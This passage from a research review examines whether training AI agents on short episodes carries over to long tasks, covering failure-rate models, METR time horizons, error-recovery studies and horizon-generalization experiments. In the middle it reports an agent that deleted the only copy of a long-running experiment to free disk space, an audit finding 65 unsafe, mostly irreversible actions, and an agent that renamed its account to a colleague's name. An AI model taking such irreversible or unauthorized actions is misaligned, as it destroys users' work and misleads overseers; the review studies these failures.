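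The results support that conclusion only for medium tasks, where six of the ten models fell below the prediction, one of them by less than a percentage point. On long tasks, eight were above it. The table shows four of them, with the prediction before the observed rate.

| Model | Short tasks | Medium: predicted / observed | Long: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% / 93% | 74% / 85% |
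| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 54% / 53% | 30% / 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% / 44% | 31% / 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% / 48% | 33% / 22% |

Some failures may also come from the test's limits. Khanal and colleagues cut off runs that used more than 120,000 input tokens. They also capped the number of steps, at 50 in one passage of the paper and 70 in another. A cap of 50 could have cut off the longest tasks, which they expected to need up to 60 steps.

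The paper attributes the faster decline to errors that cluster, but when errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs have none. For success to fall faster than p^N, the chance of a first serious error has to grow with task length. The paper's evidence suggests that longer tasks are harder from the start. The share of runs that ended before the agent had finished even one subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Those runs failed too early for accumulated errors to be the obvious cause.

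In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps that a program could check exactly. The four kinds of task were keeping several account balances up to date, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, applying a series of edits to a short text, and following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Step accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.44 over long runs, and Mittal concludes from this that the hazard rises during a run.

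Step accuracy can fall even if the hazard rate is constant or falling. The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure among runs that have not failed yet, while step accuracy also counts the steps after the first failure. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, and in the text-editing task one wrong edit makes every later answer wrong. If an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each step of a 30-step run, and gets every step after that wrong, its average accuracy is 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten.

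Mittal's other results mostly favor a constant rate. The curve p^N fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The clearest exception is the chain-following task, where Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four links, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. If the failure rate were constant, 87% at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen. That set of results probably comes from 15 attempts at each length, since every rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, and one small model did better at sixteen links than at four. The models are also old or small by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about whether current agents get worse late in a run.

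To test whether the length of the conversation caused the decline, Mittal also gave models a shortened history on the same sequence of operations. Success fell more steeply with the shortened history. This suggests that seeing their earlier work helped the models more than it hurt them, at least over 32 steps, which is too few to fill a modern model's context window.

### A falling rate with no improvement during the run

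Mittal's projections of success on longer tasks don't match the paper's own formula, p^N. With a mean step reliability of 0.61, the formula gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%. The higher figure would make sense as an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, some close to 1. Such an average falls much more slowly than p^N as tasks get longer, which could also explain Hamilton's curve.

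Suppose that, at every length, half of tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent fails at a constant rate of 0.05 per unit of length on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Pooled hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.275 |
| 1 | 95% | 61% | 78% | 0.225 |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 43% | 0.093 |
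| 10 | 61% | 1% | 31% | 0.055 |

The pooled failure rate starts at 0.275, the average of 0.05 and 0.5. At five units, the agent still succeeds on 78% of the easy tasks but only 8% of the hard ones, so easy tasks make up nine-tenths of the remaining successes. The pooled rate is then (0.05 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.08) / (0.78 + 0.08), or about 0.09. It has fallen by two-thirds, although the agent did not become more reliable on any task. Applying the formula for the 80% and 50% horizons to this mixture gives a k of about 0.8, which is within Hamilton's range for the best models.

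GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon suggest that METR's tasks are a mixture of this kind. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, gives every task its own difficulty instead of assuming that tasks of equal human length are equally hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon came out at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and under one minute for tasks picked at random. A METR researcher commented below the post that, for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks, against 42 minutes in METR's own results. If the 50% horizon is about five hours, METR's figure implies k of about 0.58, while 110 minutes is 0.37 of the 50% horizon, slightly above the 0.32 expected from a constant failure rate. Most of the apparent fall in the hazard rate could therefore come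 from differences between tasks. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since a statistician who works with METR fitted a similar model and got different 80% horizons, which he attributed partly to the reanalysis mixing measured human times with estimated ones.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

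A further cause is that the number of steps may grow more slowly than human time. *Beyond pass@1* gives typical step counts for successful runs on software tasks: 4 to 6 on a short task, 8 to 15 on a medium one and 15 to 25 on a long one. Human time grows roughly twentyfold from a three-minute task to a one-hour task, but the steps grow only about fourfold. If the number of steps N grows in proportion to t^0.6, where t is human time, and each step succeeds with the same probability p, then the success rate p^N is exactly a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight steps, and success on document tasks hardly fell with length.

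Hamilton's falling failure rate and Mittal's falling accuracy can both be right, because Hamilton compares tasks that take humans different amounts of time, while Mittal compares early and late steps in the same run. An agent could get worse as each run goes on and still show a falling failure rate across tasks, because the long tasks it finishes are mostly ones that suit it or take few steps.

### What each explanation implies for short episodes

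If agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, short episodes cover the part where failure is most likely. With k = 0.6 and a one-hour horizon, 42% of the failures on a one-hour task would happen in the first ten minutes, compared with 22% under a constant rate. The forum post *On economics of A(S)I agents* assumes this explanation. It treats k as a property of how current models are built, and concludes that dividing a long plan among fresh agents is worse than letting one agent retry, since every fresh agent starts again at the high early failure rate. That conclusion depends on the failure rate falling within runs, which METR's data can't establish. The similar slopes across many models suggest that the shape could instead come from the tasks, since all the models attempted the same ones.

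If the slope comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, training helps most when it turns hard tasks into easy ones. In the example above, the agent succeeds on 31% of tasks that are ten units long. Halving its failure rate on easy tasks would raise that to 39%, while turning half of the hard tasks into easy ones instead would raise it to 46%. Short episodes can make hard tasks easy if they require the abilities the agent lacks. We can't tell from Hamilton's curve whether short tasks require those abilities, so this explanation is compatible with both views of training.

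The case for training on short episodes would be clearer if the number of steps grew more slowly than the time t that a task takes a person. If steps grow as t^0.6 and each step is equally reliable, halving the error rate per step lets the agent finish tasks with twice as many steps at the same success rate. Those tasks take a person 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as long, compared with the doubling that the half-life model predicts.

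Training on short tasks would reach a limit if agents became more likely to make a first serious error late in a run. The clearest evidence that this happens is still Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, but their largest models hardly showed it. The test also involves none of the design decisions that constrain later work in a real project. Mittal's figures don't distinguish a late rise in first errors from a failure to recover from errors, which is a separate question.

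A handover experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would stop an agent halfway through a long task, check that the work so far is correct, and give the files and notes to a fresh copy of the same model. If agents become more reliable as they work on a task, the copy should fail more often than the original from that point on. If they become less reliable, the copy should fail less often. If the difficulty lies in the task, the two should do about equally well. Khanal and colleagues recommend restarting agents at the boundaries between subtasks, but they calculated the benefit from success rates on short tasks without testing it.

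## How error recovery changes the arithmetic, and whether short episodes can teach it

The formula p^N applies when a run fails at its first mistake. In software work, an agent can usually continue after a mistake, such as breaking a test or misunderstanding a file. It may notice the mistake and fix it, or build on it until the task can't be recovered. How often it recovers can matter more than how often it makes mistakes.

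### Adding repair to the model

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shaohuang Wang and colleagues present a simple model that includes repair. A run is always sound, damaged or failed. At each step, a sound run becomes damaged with probability q. A damaged run becomes sound again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays damaged. (This b is unrelated to the average reward in the training formula.)

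The mean number of steps before failure follows from two equations. Write T_s for the mean when the run is sound and T_d for the mean when it is damaged:

$$T_s = 1 + (1-q)\,T_s + q\,T_d, \qquad T_d = 1 + r\,T_s + (1-r-b)\,T_d$$

Each equation counts the next step and adds the average number of steps that remain after it. The first simplifies to T_s = 1/q + T_d. Putting that into the second gives

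$$T_s = \frac{r+b}{qb} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The first term is the number of steps the run spends sound, and the second is the number it spends damaged. A sound run makes a mistake every 1/q steps on average. A fraction b/(r+b) of mistakes are fatal, so a run makes (r+b)/b mistakes on average, including the fatal one. The table uses b = 5% throughout.

| Chance of a mistake per step (q) | Chance of repair per step (r) | Mistakes per run | Sound steps | Mean steps to failure |
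|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 33 | 53 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 1 | 67 | 87 |
| 3% | 20% | 5 | 167 | 187 |
| 1.5% | 20% | 5 | 333 | 353 |
| 3% | 50% | 11 | 367 | 387 |

If an agent never repairs its mistakes, halving them takes it from 53 steps to 87. Giving it a 20% chance of repair instead takes it to 187. To match that without repair, it would have to make a fifth as many mistakes. The effects of the two improvements multiply, as the fourth row shows.

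Wang and colleagues use illustrative rather than measured values of q = 3% and b = 5%. They calculate that raising r from 0 to 25% then raises the chance that a run is still alive after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. The chance that it is sound at that point, which is closer to what a final test checks, rises from about 5% to about 60%.

After an initial stretch, a run in this model fails at a constant rate per step, about 0.5% with r = 25% compared with 3% with no repair. Better recovery would therefore lengthen an agent's half-life, but it would not produce the falling failure rate that Hamilton found.

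The model's least realistic assumption is that r never changes. An agent that overlooks a mistake on the next step may be no likelier to see it fifty steps later. Suppose the agent can't repair a fifth of its mistakes and has r = 50% for the rest. The mean drops from 387 steps to 142. The most it could average is 187 steps, even if it repaired the others instantly. Cutting the unrepairable share to a tenth would raise that limit to 353. Whether short episodes are enough therefore depends partly on whether they can shrink that share.

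### What agents do after a mistake

Measuring how often real agents recover from errors requires reading their runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs such as system administration at a command line, supplied 1,851 of them; SWE-bench, where they fix reported bugs in real code, supplied 565; and BixBench, a set of biological data analyses, supplied 102. These runs averaged 33, 28 and 10 steps respectively, and the longest had 200. Most of the agents used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

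Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. An agent recovered if it made a mistake and still solved the task.

Agents failed to recover in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse one early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks.

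Their own figures support this much better for terminal work than for fixing bugs. Agents recovered from 19% of first mistakes on terminal tasks and from 72% on SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks. In the failed terminal runs that went into the published benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run lasted 24 steps. In the failed bug-fixing runs, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median run lasted 23, so the mistake was not early. Terminal runs also make up about three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake, so they dominate the overall figure.

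The reported percentages imply that agents solved about 52% of terminal runs in which nobody marked a first mistake, compared with 19% of runs in which someone did. On SWE-bench the figures are about 77% and 72%, so a marked mistake made little difference. Harder tasks probably cause both more mistakes and more failures, so even the terminal gap may overstate the damage the mistakes did.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. On SWE-bench, a failing test or error message exposes a mistake even when the agent's reasoning missed it, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks provide less feedback, and agents there recovered about as often when they noticed a mistake (18% of the time) as when they didn't (16%). In the three-state model, r is the chance that an agent both notices and fixes a mistake, and these agents seem to have lacked the ability to fix what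 they noticed. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery results directional, and the preprint still has placeholders for some of the supporting analysis.

Another of their results is that, in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The first figure looks like q = 3%, but the second doesn't mean that r, the chance of repair, is 60%, because a correct step can follow a mistake without undoing it. In roughly 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

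In a smaller study of unrepaired mistakes, Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, read 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems in which several agents cooperate to answer questions. In 68 runs, the agents saw evidence contradicting the mistake before the run ended, but an agent acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief that caused the problem, and the same loop came back in a different form.

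They also describe a run from a separate benchmark, set in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of looking him up in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. The duplicate name and the wrong recipient were both on its screen, but the renaming and the message had gone through without an error.

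All 95 runs failed, so the sample leaves out any run that an agent rescued and can't show how often agents repair mistakes. The researchers also don't yet have a human check on how reliably Claude read the runs.

### What locating the mistake achieved

Even strong models struggle to find the first mistake in a failed run. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to name the exact step where it occurred, and the best scores were 27% on SWE-bench and 32% on terminal tasks. They then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion weights, on 1,904 of the annotated runs, and it located mistakes better than the larger models did.

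The improvement in agents came from using Scout differently, to pick the attempt it rated most likely to be correct from several finished attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench. The largest gain, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks.

Choosing among finished attempts leaves q, r and b unchanged, because no agent repairs anything. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Scout could interrupt an agent as soon as it goes wrong, or reward individual steps in training, but they tested neither. A judge that scored each step reliably would make credit assignment easier in long episodes, and would let a developer reward good steps in short episodes whose final test misses a mistake. But a judge that identifies the exact mistaken step in only a minority of runs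 would often reward the wrong steps.

### Why clean examples don't teach recovery

This problem arose in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, before it arose in language models. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 why copying becomes less reliable over long runs. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. One wrong action can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy, so it errs again and drifts further. Its extra errors over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to about 10 wrong steps instead of 0.1.

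They then proposed a remedy, DAgger, with Geoffrey Gordon. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers too. Errors then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss in performance.

A language model that only copies successful runs has the same gap. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues argue that, for agents that operate websites and applications, a clean demonstration never shows how to recover from a mistake or when to stop. They trained a model on a stronger model's successful runs, then continued with reinforcement learning in simulated applications, and its score on held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. Reinforcement learning does more than teach recovery, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better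 recovery.

Still, reinforcement learning shares the property that makes DAgger work, which is that the agent trains in situations its own actions produced. In episodes of L steps, it encounters the consequences of its mistakes for at most L steps. Short episodes therefore don't expose it to problems that take 500 steps to build up.

### Which repairs a short episode can reward

An outcome reward teaches an agent to repair a mistake only if leaving the mistake alone would lower the reward. So a short episode can directly teach the repair only if the mistake shows up in that episode's test.

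Sometimes the effect of a mistake appears quickly. For example, in an episode of a dozen steps, an agent has to add a gift-wrapping option to the function that calculates prices in an online shop. It gives the function a new required input but doesn't update the invoice-printing code that calls it. At step 7 it runs the tests, which crash with a message naming the invoice file. Suppose that in 100 attempts the agent makes this mistake 40 times, repairs it 20 times, and gets everything else right. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, its average reward is 0.8. Each repaired run earns 0.2 more than average, so training makes the agent more likely to read the message and fix the call, while each unrepaired run earns 0.8 less, which makes whatever the agent did instead less likely.

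Now suppose the agent has to build the table that stores the shop's orders, and it records the time of each order as local clock time, without a time zone. The tests run on one machine, so they pass, and the reward is 1. An attempt that stored the time zone would also get 1. If every attempt passes, every reward equals the average, so the weights don't change.

Three hundred steps later in a real project, the agent has to list orders from London and Tokyo in the sequence they arrived, and it gets the order wrong. By then the table holds thousands of orders. If the agent knows which office each one came from, it can correct their times, except for orders placed in London during the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. One extra line of code at the start would have prevented the problem. An episode that ran from creating the table to producing the list would penalize the mistake, which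 is an advantage of long-episode training.

A developer can sometimes make the late effect appear earlier, either by adding a test with orders from two time zones or by starting a short episode in a project that already contains the flawed table and asking for the list. The second method would teach the agent to diagnose and repair damage it inherits, which is a large part of recovery, but not to prevent that damage. Both methods require somebody to anticipate the mistake, although a developer could also collect starting points for short episodes by stopping failed long runs when trouble appeared.

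If short episodes punish enough other unchecked assumptions, an agent might also generalize and start asking which time zone the shop uses. Nobody has measured how far such habits spread. None of these studies separates mistakes with quick effects from mistakes with late ones, so that distinction is inferred from how outcome rewards work.

Some effects of an agent's actions go unchecked, however long the episode is. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three-quarters of them irreversible. Training on that score would make such deletions more likely, and a longer episode would help only if its test checked for the missing files.

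The share of mistakes with late effects is unknown. Wang and colleagues studied 95 runs in two collections, and in the larger one the median distance from the original fault to the final failure was 5.5 steps. But they measure to the final output, and most of those runs were short, so the distance could not have been much longer. They also cite LongRCA, a benchmark of longer runs, in which the root cause lay a median of 48 steps before the end.

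One old result suggests that reinforcement learning can credit a step for a distant effect. A comment under the forum post *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. By the commenter's estimate, it was trained to look only about a minute ahead, yet it learned to make sacrifices to fight a monster for an item that helps 20 or 30 minutes later. But OpenAI Five trained on whole matches, so the benefit came within the same episode. The result is evidence that long episodes can work despite poor credit assignment, but it doesn't show that short ones would have taught the same behavior.

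### Long tasks with room for correction

Under p^N, every extra step is another chance to fail, but when an agent can repair its errors, an extra step is also a chance to fix one. According to the same comment, long versions of a task can therefore be easier than short ones. A chess grandmaster may lose a game played in a minute or two to someone they would beat with hours to think. A manager who can't reliably tell good candidates from bad ones in an interview can still build a good team over several years by replacing the people who don't work out.

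Suppose an agent does 20 steps of work with a 3% chance of a mistake at each step, and repairs nothing along the way. If it submits immediately, it succeeds 54% of the time. Now suppose it spends ten more steps testing before it submits. It makes no new mistakes in those steps, and if the work is damaged, each step has a 25% chance of repairing the damage and a 5% chance of making it permanent. The agent then succeeds 91% of the time, though the run is 50% longer.

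In that example, as in the chess one, the extra steps are spare time on the same work. A task that requires 30 steps of work doesn't provide that spare time, so the argument applies to long tasks only if they leave time for checking and checking can find the mistakes.

Software often meets both conditions. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that, as of March 1, 2026, agents with a budget similar to the cost of human labor could succeed half the time on software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. The estimate covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He puts the 50% horizon on these tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, up from the factor of about four he had earlier expected.

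His explanation is that the agent can write a set of tests and then keep improving its work against them. It still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of these, and mistakes usually aren't critical. Greenblatt adds that several AI models can write separate tests, so that one bad test doesn't ruin the project. In the three-state model, frequent testing raises r, and being able to return to an earlier version of the code lowers b. With q = 3% and r = 20%, cutting b from 5% to 0.5% raises the mean run from 187 steps to about 1,570.

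Greenblatt goes further and argues that an agent general enough to keep noticing and repairing its mistakes has no limit on its horizon. In the model, this holds only when b is exactly zero. He also thinks the 90% horizon on these tasks is much shorter than the 50% horizon, which would make sense if some runs still hit mistakes that the agent can't undo.

Easy checking lets the developer score attempts in training and lets the agent score its own work during the task. Greenblatt compares tasks the agent can check for itself, tasks only the developer can readily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance differs much more between the first two groups than between the last two. If he is right, feedback during the run contributes more to these very long horizons than the ability to reward the task in training does.

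This supports the short-episode view, at least for this kind of work. Writing a test, running it and fixing what it exposes takes a few minutes, so an agent can practice the whole cycle in a short episode and then repeat it for weeks. Learning to keep going may need longer practice, though. Greenblatt's agents often treated a project as finished before they had tried the harder improvements, and he had to push them to continue.

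Greenblatt tried his own scaffold on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. The code was poor, and the agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next. The effects of bad structure and bad priorities tend to appear late, and tests of whether the program works reveal little about either problem. Greenblatt finds that agents' judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability to do tasks. He attributes the improvement in judgment mostly to pretraining and to reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and he doesn't consider episode length. These are one researcher's estimates from a few projects that he doesn't identify, and he didn't compare models trained in different ways.

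Testing helped much less on a separate task, improving AI software that people had already heavily optimized. He estimated that the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at deciding which ideas to try.

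## Experiments that change only the number of steps

A few controlled experiments compare agents trained on short tasks with agents trained on long ones, which none of the evidence on error recovery does. They use puzzles and artificial jobs in which the longer version only needs more steps of the same kind. This is the easiest form of horizon generalization, so an agent that can't manage it is unlikely to manage a long debugging job, where later steps also need new skills.

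### Why short practice could be enough

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that learn to reach goals, trained them on nearby goals, which are easy to learn, and asked when they would also reach distant ones. Write π(a | s, g) for the probability that an agent in situation s, with goal g, takes action a. Transfer depends on the agent having this property:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w)$$

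Here w is any waypoint on the best route from s to g. A walker with this property takes the same first step toward a café across the city as toward the first street corner on the way.

Suppose such an agent always acts correctly when its goal is at most L steps away, and it is given a goal 2L steps away. It acts as if it were heading for a waypoint on the route that is within L steps, so its first action is correct. It is then one step closer, and the same reasoning applies at each step until the goal itself is within L steps. The argument works for any distance, so training on goals up to L steps away would be enough.

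For training on short tasks to carry over to long ones, the agent must act the same way in the middle of a long task as it does in a short one. A language model chooses each action based on its input text, and in a long task that text may be unlike anything it saw in training.

### Sudoku with more empty cells

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks in which the rules for choosing an action stay the same and only the number of actions grows. They used Sudoku (where the number of empty cells sets the length), the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, and shopping on a simulated website. According to labindex's entry on the study, *horizon length*, their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights.

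Longer tasks alone made reinforcement learning unstable, to the point where performance collapsed. Kim and colleagues blame credit assignment and the difficulty of finding successful attempts to learn from. Suppose a model fills each cell correctly 90% of the time, so that it solves a puzzle with N empty cells with probability S = 0.9^N, and the developer compares eight attempts at each puzzle. As *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) points out, this kind of training learns something only when a group contains both successes and failures. The probability of that is

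$$1 - S^8 - (1-S)^8$$

This comes to 97% with 10 empty cells, 65% with 20, 29% with 30 and 7% with 45. When an attempt at a puzzle with 45 empty cells fails, training discourages all 45 actions, although about 40 were right.

Kim and colleagues addressed the problem by reducing the number of effective steps, meaning the decisions between the agent and its reward. They let the agent bundle several actions into a single turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once, and they split the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 box. Both changes made training more stable and improved performance on long tasks.

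Bundling several cells into one turn doesn't change how many cells the agent has to get right, so it can raise success only if some errors occur once per turn rather than once per cell, such as misreading the board or writing a malformed command. Suppose each turn carries a 2% risk of such an error and each cell a separate 1% risk. An agent that fills 45 cells one at a time would succeed 26% of the time, compared with 47% for an agent that fills three per turn. Subgoals instead make credit assignment easier. A puzzle with 45 empty cells could give up to nine rewards, each covering about five cells, and an attempt that went wrong near the end would still earn credit for the boxes it had finished.

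Models trained with fewer effective steps also did better on longer versions of the tasks at test time, an effect Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. According to *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's automatic summary of the study, models trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45. The summary attributes this transfer to higher accuracy on each step, the mechanism that the short-episode view relies on. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which also tests Sudoku at several lengths, gives the same explanation, but its curve showing how small errors compound is schematic and not fitted to the measured runs.

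The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* goes a little further, saying that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer, harder ones without more training. That is still much weaker than saying that any short training transfers. According to WisPaper, performance collapsed in training on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells when the agent had to fill one cell per turn. The same puzzles could therefore produce either an ability that transferred or a failed training run, depending on how the researchers grouped actions into turns. Labindex adds that when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training, the models eventually collapsed.

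Packaging also requires a task whose parts can be checked separately. A program can check a Sudoku box as soon as the agent fills it, but it is much harder to write a check for the first third of a software design. The longer puzzles used the same reasoning as the shorter ones, and WisPaper reports that the agents struggled when a puzzle needed a technique missing from their training, such as the X-wing, which rules out digits by comparing two rows.

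### Data jobs with more tables

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, got much worse transfer from a model of the same size. Each of their tasks is a small data-processing job made up of 4, 8 or 16 operations, such as sorting a table or removing some of its columns. Every operation produces a new table that later ones may need. At each step, the agent sees all the tables so far and two candidate operations, one of them correct, and writes the command for the one it chooses. A tool carries out the command, or rejects it and leaves the tables unchanged. The agent may make up to twice as many calls as the job needs.

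Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B by supervised learning, which adjusts the weights so that the model copies the correct action in each example. They used no reinforcement learning. The training set for four-step jobs had 800 actions from 200 jobs. The table shows how many of 20 new jobs the model completed.

| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2 | 0 | 0 |
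| Trained on 4-step jobs | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained on jobs of the length tested | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Trained on 4-step jobs, compact view at test | – | 20 | 18 |

The model could learn to do sixteen-step jobs, since it completed 17 of 20 after training on that length. Nie and colleagues also tested single decisions after the fourth step, restoring the correct tables each time so that earlier mistakes couldn't interfere. The model trained on four-step jobs chose correctly 69% of the time in eight-step jobs and 50% of the time in sixteen-step jobs, which is about what guessing between the two candidates would give. Its individual decisions became much less reliable beyond the length it had practiced, so a small error rate compounding over more steps doesn't explain its failures on longer jobs.

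The last row of the table uses the same weights but gives the model a compact view, which still lists every table by name but shows the contents only of those that the next correct operation needs. With this view, the model's accuracy on single decisions in sixteen-step jobs rose to 98%, and it finished 18 of the 20 jobs.

The compact view also gives the model a hint, because the visible tables point to the right operation. To test how much the hint mattered, Nie and colleagues named the relevant tables in the full view. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step jobs, compared with 19 when it had the same hint and the compact view. Showing only the two most recent tables, which requires no knowledge of the right answer, helped very little. The model completed none of 20 jobs in one test and 4 in another. Text length wasn't the whole problem either, since adding eight irrelevant tables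 to eight-step jobs more than quadrupled the text the model had to read but reduced completions only from 8 of 20 to 7.

Models can fail when the view changes, even if the number of steps stays the same. Three models trained on sixteen-step jobs in the compact view each completed all 50 test jobs in that view and none in the full view. The failure to generalize from four steps to sixteen may therefore be due less to length than to unfamiliar input, which violates the equality that the waypoint argument requires.

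If so, a scaffold that makes each step of a long task look like a step in a short one could help agents trained on short tasks complete longer ones. In these experiments, though, an evaluator that already knew the next correct step chose what to show the agent. On real work, the agent or its scaffold would have to work out what was relevant, which may be much of the difficulty.

Nie and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. After training only on experiments of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 runs on short experiments, 15 of 30 on medium ones and 5 of 30 on those that need 41 to 100 actions. Longer experiments in ScienceWorld tend to be of different kinds, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

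After training on a mixture of lengths, the model matched the reference action more often than after short-only training, 82% of the time compared with 70%, but it completed fewer runs, 27 of 90 compared with 46. The training sets also differed in variety, so length may not explain the drop in completed runs. For command-line agents, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer trajectories helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

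### Longer routes on a map

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a task that seems well suited to the waypoint argument, finding the shortest path between two places on a map. Any stretch of a shortest path is the shortest path between its ends, so a long problem consists entirely of short ones.

*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* tested transfer to new maps separately from transfer to longer paths. It illustrates the first with a person who learns to find their way around New York and can then do it in Paris with a map. Models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on longer paths.

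Tong and colleagues attribute the failure to "recursive instability". A model that has learned short paths can solve a long one by applying what it learned repeatedly, each time starting from its previous result. The term seems to mean that this repetition fails even though the model can do each piece separately. Ordinary compounding of errors would reduce success less. A model that solved 95% of ten-step problems and handled each ten-step piece of a longer path just as reliably would still solve 81% of forty-step problems. Much lower rates would mean that the model performs the pieces worse inside a long problem than separately, as Nie's model did.

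Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend what the models could do, which was limited by the coverage of the training data. Extra computation at test time improved performance but did not fix the failures on longer paths. At least for this task, these results are evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning on short problems will keep increasing the length of the problems a model can solve.

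### A small share of longer examples

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from random weights, which let the researchers control everything it learned. Most studies start with a pretrained model, whose training text may already contain long plans. The tasks resemble crafting in a video game. The agent has a set of materials, some of them useless, and must make a target item by combining materials into intermediate products. For example, one recipe combines a crystalgrain and a glowfern to make a quartz solution. The prompt doesn't include the recipes, so the model has to learn them in training.

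Short tasks need 1 to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more. Each attempt is limited to 20 steps. Training consisted of 9,000 updates on written examples, again without reinforcement learning. The table gives the average success rate per attempt for different mixtures. The percentages in the first column are shares of the available data at each length.

| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
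|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 92.5% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| All short, 50% of middle | 91.3% | 48.7% | 0.8% |
| All short, all middle | 98.0% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
| All short, all middle, 50% of long | 98.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

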